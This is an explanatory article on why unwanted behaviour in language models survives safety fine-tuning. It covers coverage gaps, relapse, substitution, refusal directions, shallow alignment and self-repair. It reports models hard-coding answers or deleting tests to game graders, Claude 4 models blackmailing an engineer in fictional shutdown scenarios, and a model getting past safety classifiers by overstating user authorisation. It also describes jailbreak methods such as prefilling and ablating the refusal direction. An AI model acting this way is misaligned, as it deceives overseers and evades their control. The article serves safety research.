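# Rerouting of Unwanted Behaviour after Targeted Safety Fine-Tuning

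## What it means for a behaviour to return by another route

Safety fine-tuning is further training of an AI model to make harmful or unwanted behaviour rarer. Developers use it, for example, to make chatbots refuse requests for help with weapons, or to stop coding assistants from cheating on the tests that grade their programs. They usually judge the result by comparing how often the model misbehaves on a set of test prompts before and after the extra training. That rate often falls a long way, but it is harder to establish what happened to the behaviour. The model may have lost it altogether, or it may still misbehave on prompts that nobody tested, start again after another round of training, or do something else that achieves the same thing.

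The *target behaviour* is the specific behaviour that a round of safety fine-tuning is meant to reduce. *Suppression* is a fall in the measured rate of that behaviour, whatever has happened inside the model. *Rerouting* covers cases in which the behaviour, or its purpose, persists after suppression.

### How training shapes a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. The network consists of simple units joined by connections of different strengths, called weights. The weights determine what the model does with any input, and training adjusts them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into two main stages. In pretraining, developers train the network on an enormous amount of data for weeks or months, which gives it broad knowledge. In post-training, they refine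 the resulting base model for use, with less computation. Safety fine-tuning is part of post-training, so it changes a network that has already acquired most of its knowledge.

Fine-tuning can take two forms. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply prompts with good answers and adjust the weights to make those answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the two by the source of the text, which is expert demonstrations in supervised fine-tuning and the model's own generations in reinforcement learning. This matters for rerouting because reinforcement learning favours any answer that scores well, including answers that no developer had in mind. For example, a program that tricks its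 tests can get as high a reward as one that works. Getting a high reward without doing what the reward was supposed to measure is called *reward hacking*.

When training stops, the weights stay fixed and people start using the model. Many current models reason by writing out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before they answer. Developers often fine-tune a released model again to fix problems or update its knowledge.

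### Coverage gap, relapse and substitution

Models that rarely misbehave can work very differently inside. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that two models can give identical outputs while one relies on a robust rule and the other on a brittle shortcut. The difference shows up only when conditions change.

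A *coverage gap* occurs when the target behaviour still appears on inputs or in situations that the training did not reach. For example, a dog trained at home not to beg at the dinner table might still beg at the grandparents' house, where nobody has trained it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) largely attribute a failure in Anthropic's Claude 4 models to such a gap. The models sometimes chose to blackmail an engineer in fictional scenarios where the models faced shutdown. Nearly all of their safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, whereas in the scenarios the model acted on its own with software tools.

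*Relapse* means that the target behaviour, or knowledge that developers tried to remove, returns after someone trains the model further. Similarly, a dog trained not to beg at home may start again after guests spend a fortnight slipping it scraps. The new training may be intended to strip the model of its safeguards, or it may have nothing to do with safety. *Durability* is how well suppression survives further training.

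The dog may instead give up begging for good and start taking food off the kitchen counter. In *substitution*, training suppresses one unwanted behaviour, and a different one that serves the same end becomes more common as a result. Similarly, when a therapist blocks a habit that an anxious patient uses to feel safe, the patient may replace it with another, often less visible, habit that does the same job. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a study of groups of interacting language models, cites work by Rachman and colleagues on these habits.

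Coverage gaps, relapse and substitution require different measurements. To find a coverage gap, researchers test the same weights on new kinds of prompt. To find relapse, they have to train the model again. To find substitution, they have to measure a behaviour other than the one they tried to suppress, which means guessing in advance what that behaviour might be.

The line between a coverage gap and substitution also depends on how broadly the target is defined. The dog's raid on the counter is a substitute if the owner wanted to stop begging, but if the owner wanted to stop the dog from eating human food, it is the target behaviour continuing in a place the training missed. The same ambiguity arises when a coding model replaces one trick for fooling its tests with another, so a study needs to define its target before it reports a rate. It can also be hard to tell whether two behaviours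 serve "the same end". In reinforcement learning this is fairly clear, since both tricks earn the same reward, but when a chatbot becomes less flattering and more evasive, attributing a common purpose to the two behaviours is often guesswork.

### What does the adapting

The idea of substitution has an older form in AI theory. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, describes a decision procedure that ranks option X as best. A designer dislikes X and adds a penalty P that seems to exclude everything like it. The procedure may then choose X′, the option most similar to X that does not trigger P.

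*Nearest unblocked strategy* gives three preconditions for the argument. Something must be searching for options that satisfy a criterion, the space of options must be too rich for anyone to list everything close to the blocked option, and the designers must be unable to specify exactly what they value. Tic-tac-toe is not rich enough, because a designer can check every square and confirm that none is strategically almost equivalent to the centre. A system that maximises human happiness in the real world does meet the richness condition, because a ban on giving people heroin leaves other drugs and other tricks. The article adds that people who obey only the letter of the law often behave this way. When a legislature outlaws a profitable practice, a similar one that barely complies tends to appear.

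Substitution requires a search, but a finished model with fixed weights does not search for a way around its safety training between conversations. Its weights stay the same, unlike a tumour's cells, which keep dividing and mutating during treatment. Some products store notes from earlier conversations and feed them back in as text, which can alter the answers but not the weights. If such a model starts to misbehave more in March than it did in February, the cause is what people are asking it, the software around it, or an update.

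Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights as it searches for behaviour that scores well. If the scoring rule penalises one exploit but still rewards another, each update makes the rewarded exploit a little more likely, without the model having to plan it.

Users who want a forbidden answer also adapt, trying different phrasings until one works and then sharing it. An input that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse is a *jailbreak*. When a new jailbreak spreads, users know more but the model is unchanged. Developers, however, change the model each time they retrain it. Barez and colleagues note that earlier test results then describe a previous version of the model, not the one that is running.

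A search for another route can also happen without any change to the model's weights. A model that reasons and uses tools can try one means, run into an obstacle and try another, all within a single task. Anthropic reports rare cases of this in its internal use of its model Mythos 5.1. The model worked around safety classifiers (filters that screen for harmful content) or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In these cases the model does something like looking for a way around, but the obstacle is in the current task, and the search starts afresh with the next one.

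### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A coding assistant sometimes cheats when it cannot solve a task. In 20% of difficult tasks it hard-codes the answers that the tests expect, so the program passes without doing real work. In another 8% it deletes the tests that fail. The developers use safety fine-tuning to reduce hard-coding, and its rate drops from 20% to 1%. The important figure is now the rate of test deletion.

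If the rate of test deletion is still 8%, the assistant has a real problem, but one that existed before the training and was not changed by it. Someone who measured test deletion only after the fine-tuning could easily mistake it for a new behaviour that replaced hard-coding. If the rate has instead fallen to 3%, the training seems to have taught the assistant something broader than "do not hard-code answers", since it also suppressed a behaviour that nobody targeted.

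A rise in test deletion to 14% suggests substitution, but the before-and-after comparison cannot establish it, because the developers both trained against hard-coding and trained the model for longer. To separate the two effects, they need a control, a second copy of the original model trained for equally long by the same method on data unrelated to cheating. The table shows how the control changes the interpretation. Test deletion starts at 8% in every row.

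| Test deletion after safety fine-tuning | Test deletion in the control | Difference | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8% | 0 points | The safety data left test deletion alone |
| 3% | 8% | −5 points | Suppression spread to test deletion |
| 14% | 8% | +6 points | Substitution |
| 14% | 13% | +1 point | Almost any further training would have raised the rate |
| 8% | 3% | +5 points | Substitution, behind a rate that looks unchanged |

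The last row is easy to miss because the rate of test deletion stays at 8%, but this is a relative increase if neutral training alone would have brought the rate down to 3%.

This precaution is needed because neutral data does affect behaviour. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) recounts earlier work by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on common instruction data unintentionally weakened models' safety. *DataShield* (2026) looked inside models before and after fine-tuning on harmless examples and found that the fine-tuned models could still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones but were more inclined to comply.

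Training on neutral data can also reduce an unwanted behaviour. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong answer, and then tried to train the cheating out. In one small model, plain reinforcement learning left the cheating rate at 74.8%, but further training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples reduced it to 5.2%. Anyone who had added safety data to that last round without running a control would have credited the safety data with the drop.

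Even a clear gap between the model and its control may not show substitution. With 200 test tasks for each model, 14% against 8% means 28 cases against 16, and chance alone would produce a difference that large roughly one time in twenty. If the extra deletions cluster in the tasks where the original model used to hard-code answers, substitution is a good explanation. If they are spread evenly over all tasks, the safety data may have raised test deletion for some unrelated reason.

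Substitution can also be partial. If the assistant never cheats in both ways on the same task, its total rate of cheating fell from 28% to 15%. Hard-coding fell by 19 points, and a 6-point rise in test deletion offset part of this. The model is still better, but by much less than the drop in hard-coding from 20% to 1% suggests.

### Four questions for any study of suppression

How much weight a reported fall in misbehaviour deserves depends on whether the study included a held-out evaluation and a control, whether anyone trained the model further afterwards, and whether the incentive for the behaviour remained.

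A *held-out evaluation* tests a model on situations that differ in kind from those used in its safety training, rather than on new examples of the same kind. Kutasov and colleagues trained a Claude model on thousands of invented dilemmas much like those in their test, and in the best version its rate of misbehaviour on the test fell from 22% to about 1%. Separate automated audits, covering other kinds of situation, did not show a matching improvement. Training on conversations in which the model advises a *user* about a dilemma did as well on the test with far less data. It also gave better results on the broader audit, a difference the test alone would not have revealed.

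The worked example sets the standard for a control, and studies meet it to varying degrees. He and colleagues compared several suppression methods fairly by using the same number of prompts and weight updates for each. Their comparison can rank the methods, but it cannot isolate the effect of the safety data because it does not show what the same amount of neutral training would have done to the original cheating model.

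The same experiments show that further training can partly restore a suppressed behaviour, which is why it belongs among the questions. On a larger model, supervised fine-tuning cut cheating from 70.3% to 5.9%. Training the suppressed model on the 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples raised cheating to 11.1%, while training it instead on 2,000 examples of the original cheating raised it to 35.5%. In a second set of experiments, however, He and colleagues suppressed a broad tendency to give harmful answers, and training on the reasoning data barely changed it.

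The question about incentives matters most in reinforcement learning. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a coding model against flawed tests that it could pass by cheating in three ways. When they blocked two of the three, cheating concentrated on the one that still earned a reward. When they removed the incentive to cheat by rewarding correct solutions instead, the share of answers that cheated fell from 0.40 to 0.03. But after they restored the flawed tests, the model returned to regular cheating in only 22 training steps, compared with 164 the first time.

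## What fine-tuning leaves intact inside the network

Beigi and colleagues' coding model went back to cheating much faster than it had first learned to cheat. The training in between had stopped the cheating but probably left much of what the cheating depended on in place. Researchers can check a guess like this by reading every weight in the network, recording how each part responds to a prompt, and switching parts off to see what changes.

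### How small changes in weights can silence a behaviour

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. For each token, the network keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), made up of thousands of neurons, process the information at each token. After the last layer, the network converts the list into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and a higher logit makes a token more likely.

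An MLP neuron has two sets of weights, a key k that determines what the neuron responds to and a value v that determines what it adds to the stream x when it responds. The neuron adds σ(k·x)v to the stream. The product k·x is large when x matches the key, and the function σ turns negative numbers into numbers close to zero.

Suppose one neuron makes swear words more likely whenever k·x is positive, and k·x is 0.5 on a certain prompt. Fine-tuning adjusts 1,000 neurons in earlier layers so that each lowers k·x by 0.0006. This brings k·x down to −0.1, and the neuron's output falls almost to zero, although its own weights are unchanged and no other weight has changed much. On a prompt where k·x started at 2, it would still be 1.4, and the neuron would fire. The swearing disappears from ordinary prompts, but the part of the network that produced it is still there.

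### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, considered whether fine-tuning deletes an existing ability, covers it with a small transformation they called a *wrapper*, or makes the model rely on a different ability instead. Since nobody has a full list of what a large language model can do, they worked mostly with small transformers whose abilities they had chosen themselves.

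In one experiment, researchers trained a model to count occurrences of a given letter in a string, and the letter was almost always *a*. They then fine-tuned it to count *b*, using strings that contained exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model could solve the new task by counting *a* as before and adding one, and the evidence suggests it did something like this. After fine-tuning with small weight updates, the model no longer gave the count of *a*, but removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored that ability.

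A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity, could also still recover the count of *a* from the fine-tuned model. This is weaker evidence than removing neurons, which changed what the model did. A model may contain information that it never uses, and Barez and colleagues urge caution in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information.

The third test retrained the model on its old task. The model recovered its performance within about 3,000 steps, or within 100 to 1,000 if the original training had included *b* often enough. A comparison model that had first learned to count *b* needed 4,500 steps and larger weight updates to learn to count *a*.

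Jain and colleagues repeated the retraining test on models that write short children's stories. They trained the models to stop writing plot twists, then to write them again. The fairest comparison is between models that used twists in 12% of their stories at the start of this retraining. After 30 steps, models that had once known how to write twists used them in 44% to 56% of stories, depending on the size of the updates, while a model that had never seen a twist used them in 31%. Nearly all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may be based on as few as 16 stories, and a gap of this size could be due to chance. The models' prediction error is firmer evidence. In the models that had once known twists, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the comparison models never reached.

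Whether fine-tuning only adds a wrapper around the model's existing computation depends on how gently the model is trained. Fine-tuning did alter that computation when the updates were larger and the data offered no shortcut, so a developer who trains long and hard enough may also change it.

### Toxicity in GPT-2 and later models

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, asked the same question about a real safety method applied to ordinary language. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of continuations, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other while penalising large departures from the model's original behaviour. They applied it to GPT-2 Medium, already an old model, to reduce toxic text. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke such text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

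Before the training, Lee and colleagues had found neurons whose values promote insults and swear words. DPO barely changed the weights of these neurons or of the rest of the network. The cosine similarity between old and new weights, which is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction, was above 0.99 throughout. But the toxic neurons responded less strongly, because many tiny changes in earlier layers had added up to a shift that tended to move the residual stream out of the region that activates them. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the ability to produce toxic text without removing it.

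This differs from the wrapper in the counting models, where a few neurons, often in later layers, accounted for most of the effect. Lee and colleagues suspected that the penalty for drifting explains the difference, because it discourages large changes in any one place and ordinary fine-tuning usually lacks it. They did not test this by training without the penalty.

The conclusion has held up better than the explanation. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) took four original models and set only the toxic neurons to their post-DPO activity levels. If DPO worked only by quieting these neurons, this should have reduced toxicity as much as DPO does. In GPT-2 Medium, it lowered the toxicity score from 0.545 to 0.465, whereas DPO lowered it to 0.210. Across the four models, the 256 most toxic neurons accounted for between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's effect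 on toxicity.

The rest came from small shifts across all of the MLP neurons. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of them pushed the stream less towards toxicity, and the others pushed it more. When Yang and colleagues copied only the helpful shifts into the original models, toxicity fell about as much as it does under DPO, and by more in two of the four models. This is not very surprising, because they had left out all the neurons that shifted towards toxicity. This explanation is also much less simple than one based on a few hundred neurons, because it involves half the neurons in a network.

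Yang and colleagues infer that DPO suppresses harmful abilities without removing them, and that a small disturbance anywhere in the network might expose them. DPO's very small weight changes make this plausible, but the researchers did not test it by disturbing the trained models.

### Refusal as a direction

Toxicity is a property of the model's words, but much safety fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse certain requests, so the model must tell those requests apart from others. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied this with artificial instructions that each combined a task and an object. Neither part was harmful alone, but some combinations were unsafe, much as "design" is harmless with "bicycle" but not with "bomb". They trained small models to give a fixed refusal to the unsafe combinations.

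The resulting weight change acted mainly on unsafe instructions and had almost no effect on safe ones. Safe and unsafe instructions formed separate clusters inside the network, and better training methods pushed the clusters further apart. Jain and colleagues found similar clusters in the chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. In the artificial setup, successful jailbreaks produced internal activity close to that of safe instructions, so they hardly triggered the change that leads to refusal.

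After safety fine-tuning, the unsafe cluster was also stretched mainly along one *direction*, meaning one particular pattern of change in the residual stream's thousands of numbers. A single direction accounted for about 62% of the variation among unsafe instructions, compared with 12% among safe ones.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one direction in each of 13 open chat models that largely controlled whether the model refused. Removing activity along that direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding activity along it made them refuse harmless ones. This fits the view that safety training adds a thin layer over intact abilities, since the models could still write the answers they had been refusing to give.

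Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, later found that several independent directions, and whole regions of directions, control refusal, rather than a single one. One direction may be enough to change the behaviour without being the only thing the model uses to produce it.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent a request's harmfulness along a separate direction from refusal. Pushing a model along the harmfulness direction made it treat harmless requests as harmful, while pushing it along the refusal direction tended to make it refuse without changing whether it judged the request harmful. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place.

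The finding that successful jailbreaks look like safe instructions does not necessarily contradict this. In the artificial setup, the model had learned to refuse every unsafe instruction, so the clusters could not show whether a jailbreak had hidden the harm or only weakened the refusal. The *DataShield* experiments support the distinction between recognising harm and refusing. After harmless fine-tuning, models could still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones but complied more often. In such cases the link from recognising harm to refusing has weakened, and the model does not need to relearn what is harmful. That link may be quite narrow, since refusals often depend heavily on the first few words of the answer.

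### Self-repair within a single pass

In all of these studies, the unwanted ability survives because training barely changed it. Research on damaged networks suggests that an ability could also survive because other parts of the network take over when one part fails. This is called *self-repair*, and it is easy to mistake for rerouting.

To measure how later components compensate for a disabled one, researchers give a model a prompt such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" and record how much each component adds directly to the logit for "baseball". They then run the prompt again but replace one component's output with its output from an unrelated prompt. Disabling a component like this is called *ablation*. If the later components contributed the same amounts as before, the logit would fall by the amount the ablated component used to add. Often it falls by less, because the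 later components have changed their contributions.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the change in the logit when a component is ablated, minus the change in that component's direct effect. In the paper's example, an attention head adds 0.5 to the correct logit. Ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, so self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

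The effect can be large. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts. When they disabled the attention heads in layer 18 on one prompt, those in layer 20 contributed more. Some late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the leading answer, and they lowered it less after an ablation. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the loss explained 92% of the variance in the compensation.

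McGrath and colleagues' model was never trained with dropout, so dropout can't explain its backups. The technique would otherwise be a natural explanation, because it randomly disables parts of a network during training and so rewards having backups.

Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads in several families of models, using varied ordinary text instead of a set of factual prompts. They found that self-repair was usually partial and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it overcorrected, leaving the right answer with a higher logit than before the ablation.

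Some of this repair needs no backup at all. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's overall size, S. Removing a component usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. If S′ is the size after ablation, and no later component responds, the logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

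Suppose the original logit is 15, the head added 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.3 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. The 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this rescaling, though they consider the figure rough.

Another part of the apparent repair comes from neurons that counteract earlier components. If one component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Disabling the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 rather than 1, even though no other component has taken over the first one's function. Rushing and Nanda warned that much apparent repair could be this kind of by-product, because ablation puts a network into states that no real prompt would produce.

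### The challenge to self-repair

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) took this suspicion much further. A component that switches on when another fails can look identical, after a single ablation, to one that always counteracts the other. Gradually weakening the signal can tell them apart. A backup should do little until the signal drops below some level, whereas a component that always counteracts the other should change in proportion to the signal.

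They tested this on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge factual statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried between 53% and 57% of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in these core neurons along a scale λ, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 carries no information about the verdict, and −1 is the signal from a matching statement with the opposite answer. They then measured how much each later component contributed to the correct verdict, E(λ), and fitted a straight line:

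E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of a component's contribution that does not depend on the core neurons, and γ is the strength of its connection to them. A component with a negative γ contributes more as the core signal weakens, so it would look like a backup in an ordinary ablation study. Of 81 components that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to the results at 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the results at ½ and −½ fairly well. One neuron in Gemma 2 opposed the correct verdict by 2.1 under normal conditions. As Ahmad and colleagues weakened the core signal and then reversed it, the neuron's opposition shrank and then became support, which reached 3.9.

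The strength of these connections also correlated with how closely the two components' weights lined up, which is a property of the network before any ablation. The base models, which had not been instruction-tuned, responded the same way, another case of fine-tuning leaving earlier mechanisms in place.

For this task, the results are good evidence against backup components that become active after damage, but they do not settle the matter for language models in general. Ahmad and colleagues studied one kind of question at one token, and chose components whose weights were visibly connected to words for truth and falsehood. Rushing and Nanda's claim that self-repair has no single mechanism covered ordinary text of every kind. The two studies' findings on rescaling also differ, and in the newer study it explained at most 4.5% of the response. This may be partly because replacing a signal with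 its opposite need not shrink the residual stream, whereas deleting it usually does.

### Why self-repair is not evidence of rerouting

Even if some components do act as backups, that would not show that safety fine-tuning creates a new route to a forbidden behaviour. Self-repair happens while the network processes a single prompt with its weights fixed, and the network works as before once the ablation is removed. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and any new route would have to be in the changed weights. The Chinchilla results also concern factual recall in a model that nobody had trained to avoid giving the answer.

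To show that safety fine-tuning had built a new route, researchers would need to compare the model before and after training, along with a control trained on neutral data. They would look for a component that, when disabled, reduces the unwanted behaviour only in the safety-trained model. The toxicity studies come closest, since they compare the same network before and after training, and they mostly found the original mechanism still working, but more weakly. Almost half of the neurons pushed more towards toxicity after DPO, but the combined push fell, so this is not a new route either.

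Self-repair is a more direct problem for safeguards that switch off parts of a finished model. A developer who disables one component and sees little change may wrongly conclude that it was unimportant. Harmful information may also reach the output through several components at once, and then blocking one will not be enough.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceRouter*, designed a safeguard to address this second problem. It finds neurons that respond specifically to harmful content, briefly switches them off to see which later neurons they influence, and then suppresses the whole chain whenever the model runs. With the safeguard, Llama 3 8B resisted an average of 99.6% of attacks across five kinds of jailbreak, up from 63.2%, while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 71.3% to 70.5%. Suppressing the whole chain also worked better than suppressing only its first neurons,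 in both language models and image generators.

Blocking a chain suppresses more neurons than blocking only its start, which might explain some of the advantage. Shi and colleagues partly rule this out with an image generator. Suppressing the harmful chain raised the generator's rate of safe outputs from 82.2% to 99.2%, whereas suppressing random neurons to the same degree lowered it to 68.7%. Some harmful output remains under single-neuron suppression, which they describe as the model bypassing the block. But the weights never changed during these tests, so any path around the block already existed.

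## Refusals decided in the first few words

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, including what the model has already written. An answer that opens with "I cannot" nearly always continues as a refusal, because people who write that they cannot help seldom go on to help. If the model opens by agreeing, it usually goes on to do what the user asked.

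Safety fine-tuning can make a model look safe by changing little more than its opening words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts to comply with a harmful request 80% of the time and, once it has started, finishes the harmful answer 90% of the time. It then gives a harmful answer in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases. If training lowers the first number to 1% and leaves the second unchanged, the rate falls to 0.9%, and the behaviour looks almost completely suppressed. But whenever something gets the model to start complying, it still finishes the harmful answer 90% of the time.

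Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, called this pattern *shallow safety alignment* and found strong evidence for it in two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B.

### Measuring the change token by token

Qi and colleagues compared each chat model (the aligned model) with the base model it came from. They used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. At position k of an answer it is

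D(k) = Σ P(v) ln [P(v) / Q(v)]

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. P(v) is the aligned model's probability for v, given the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer, and Q(v) is the base model's probability for v given the same text. The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly.

A toy example has a vocabulary of two tokens, one that refuses and one that complies. At the first position, the aligned model gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and the base model gives them 0.20 and 0.80. The KL divergence is 0.95 ln(0.95/0.20) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.80) = 1.48 − 0.14 = 1.34. Twenty tokens into a harmful answer, the aligned model gives 0.60 and 0.40, and the base model gives 0.55 and 0.45. The divergence there is about 0.005, so safety training has hardly changed what the model would write next.

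Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each of 330 harmful requests, then calculated the divergence at every token position in these answers. In both model families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on.

A second experiment tested whether the opening matters as much as this suggests. Llama 2's chat model began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no safety training, answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully. When Qi and colleagues started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the harmful share fell to 2.1%. In Gemma's base model, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The Llama chat model rarely gave harmful answers by itself, but it did so in 42.1% of cases when they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when they supplied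 the first 40.

### Why training concentrates on the opening

Qi and colleagues point out that ordinary training data contains almost nothing that would teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers do not start by helping with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening that the scoring could penalise.

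*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason, which applies even when the training data contains complete refusals. In supervised fine-tuning, the push on the correct token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. A token at 0.1 gets a push of 0.9, and one at 0.95 gets a push of 0.05. Base models can already predict the words after "I cannot" fairly well, so training on those words changes the model less.

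Lyu and colleagues' proof covers both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, but it assumes that the base model becomes almost certain of each next token after some point. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, next-token probabilities rose sharply after the first positions but did not come close to certainty, though Lyu and colleagues argue that around 0.5 is already high for open-ended text. At 0.5, training still pushes on a token half as strongly as it could, so the argument explains why training changes the opening more than later tokens, but it explains less well why later tokens would barely change.

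### Protecting the opening from later training

If refusal depends on a few tokens, a little further training should undo it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The model's token probabilities changed most at the first few positions in the answer.

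They then tried holding those positions in place. Their method multiplies the training signal for each token by a weight

w = 2 / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

where Δ is the log of the token's probability under the original aligned model minus the log of its probability under the model in training. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the model makes the token more likely than it originally was. A larger β makes it shrink faster. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once training has made a token ten times more likely, its weight is about 0.02 if it is the third token of the answer and 0.89 if it is the thirtieth.

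With this constraint, fine-tuning on the harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers to only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without it. The constraint also helped with harmless data. Training Llama 2 to summarise conversations raised the rate to 23.4% without the constraint but only 3.2% with it, and the summaries were almost as good. The constraint reduced performance more on school mathematics, where accuracy was 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

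A company that fine-tunes its own model on customers' data can impose such a constraint, but not on someone who has downloaded the weights. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) develops the idea by finding the tokens whose probabilities differ most between the aligned and base models and constraining those during later fine-tuning.

### Training a model to recover from a bad start

The other remedy is to train the model on examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and a refusal follows, which ordinary data leaves out. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 of these examples. In training, the refusal came at the start half the time and after 1 to 100 harmful tokens the other half. They mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful.

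After this training, starting the model's answer with five harmful tokens led to a harmful answer in 2.8% of cases, down from 42.1%. With 40 tokens, the rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. An attack that automatically searches for text to add to the request succeeded 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%. Sampling answers under many different settings until one was harmful worked for 11.3% of requests, down from 54.9%. The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell only slightly. Training on harmful examples could still undo the refusals, though often less completely. A method called PEARL extends recovery training to behaviours other than refusal.

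Lyu and colleagues tested whether a model trained to recover from a harmful opening would also recover when the harmful text came later, after the model had begun to refuse. They gave Llama 2's chat model three kinds of further training. The first, on plain refusals, controls for the extra safety training. The table shows how often the model went on to give a harmful answer after harmful passages of 25 and 100 tokens.

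| Further training | At the start, 25 tokens | At the start, 100 tokens | Within a refusal, 25 tokens | Within a refusal, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery from a harmful opening | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recovery from harmful text at varying points | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Recovery training clearly carried over to the new position but did not fully cover it. Training on harmful text at varying points mostly closed that gap. It also cut the success rate of the automatic search attack from 34.5% to 2.5%, but the 34.5% is for the original chat model, so the drop does not show how much plain refusal training would have achieved.

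Newer models have the same weakness. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) reports that 25 harmful tokens cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10% in several models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, released in 2025. The rate fell more slowly in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, from the same year, but was below 25% after 100 tokens. The researchers counted a refusal only if a stock phrase appeared in the next 50 tokens, so they may have missed some refusals worded differently.

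In the same tests, a recovery-trained version of Gemma 2 9B refused between 47% and 61% of requests after 500 harmful tokens, depending on the test set, whereas the original model almost never refused. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues see recovery training as moving the point of failure to later in the answer.

They also found that the models still represented the harm internally while writing it. Chat software puts a marker before each of the model's turns, which is where refusal training normally takes effect. Inserting this marker again in the middle of a harmful answer brought Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate back above 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens. In open models, a simple classifier applied to the network's activity at the marker detected nearly all harmful answers, up to 2,500 tokens into the answer. This fits the earlier finding that models represent harmfulness separately from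 refusal. The check does not change the model's weights, so it is an added safeguard rather than a deeper form of training.

### How the training method changes where refusal is located

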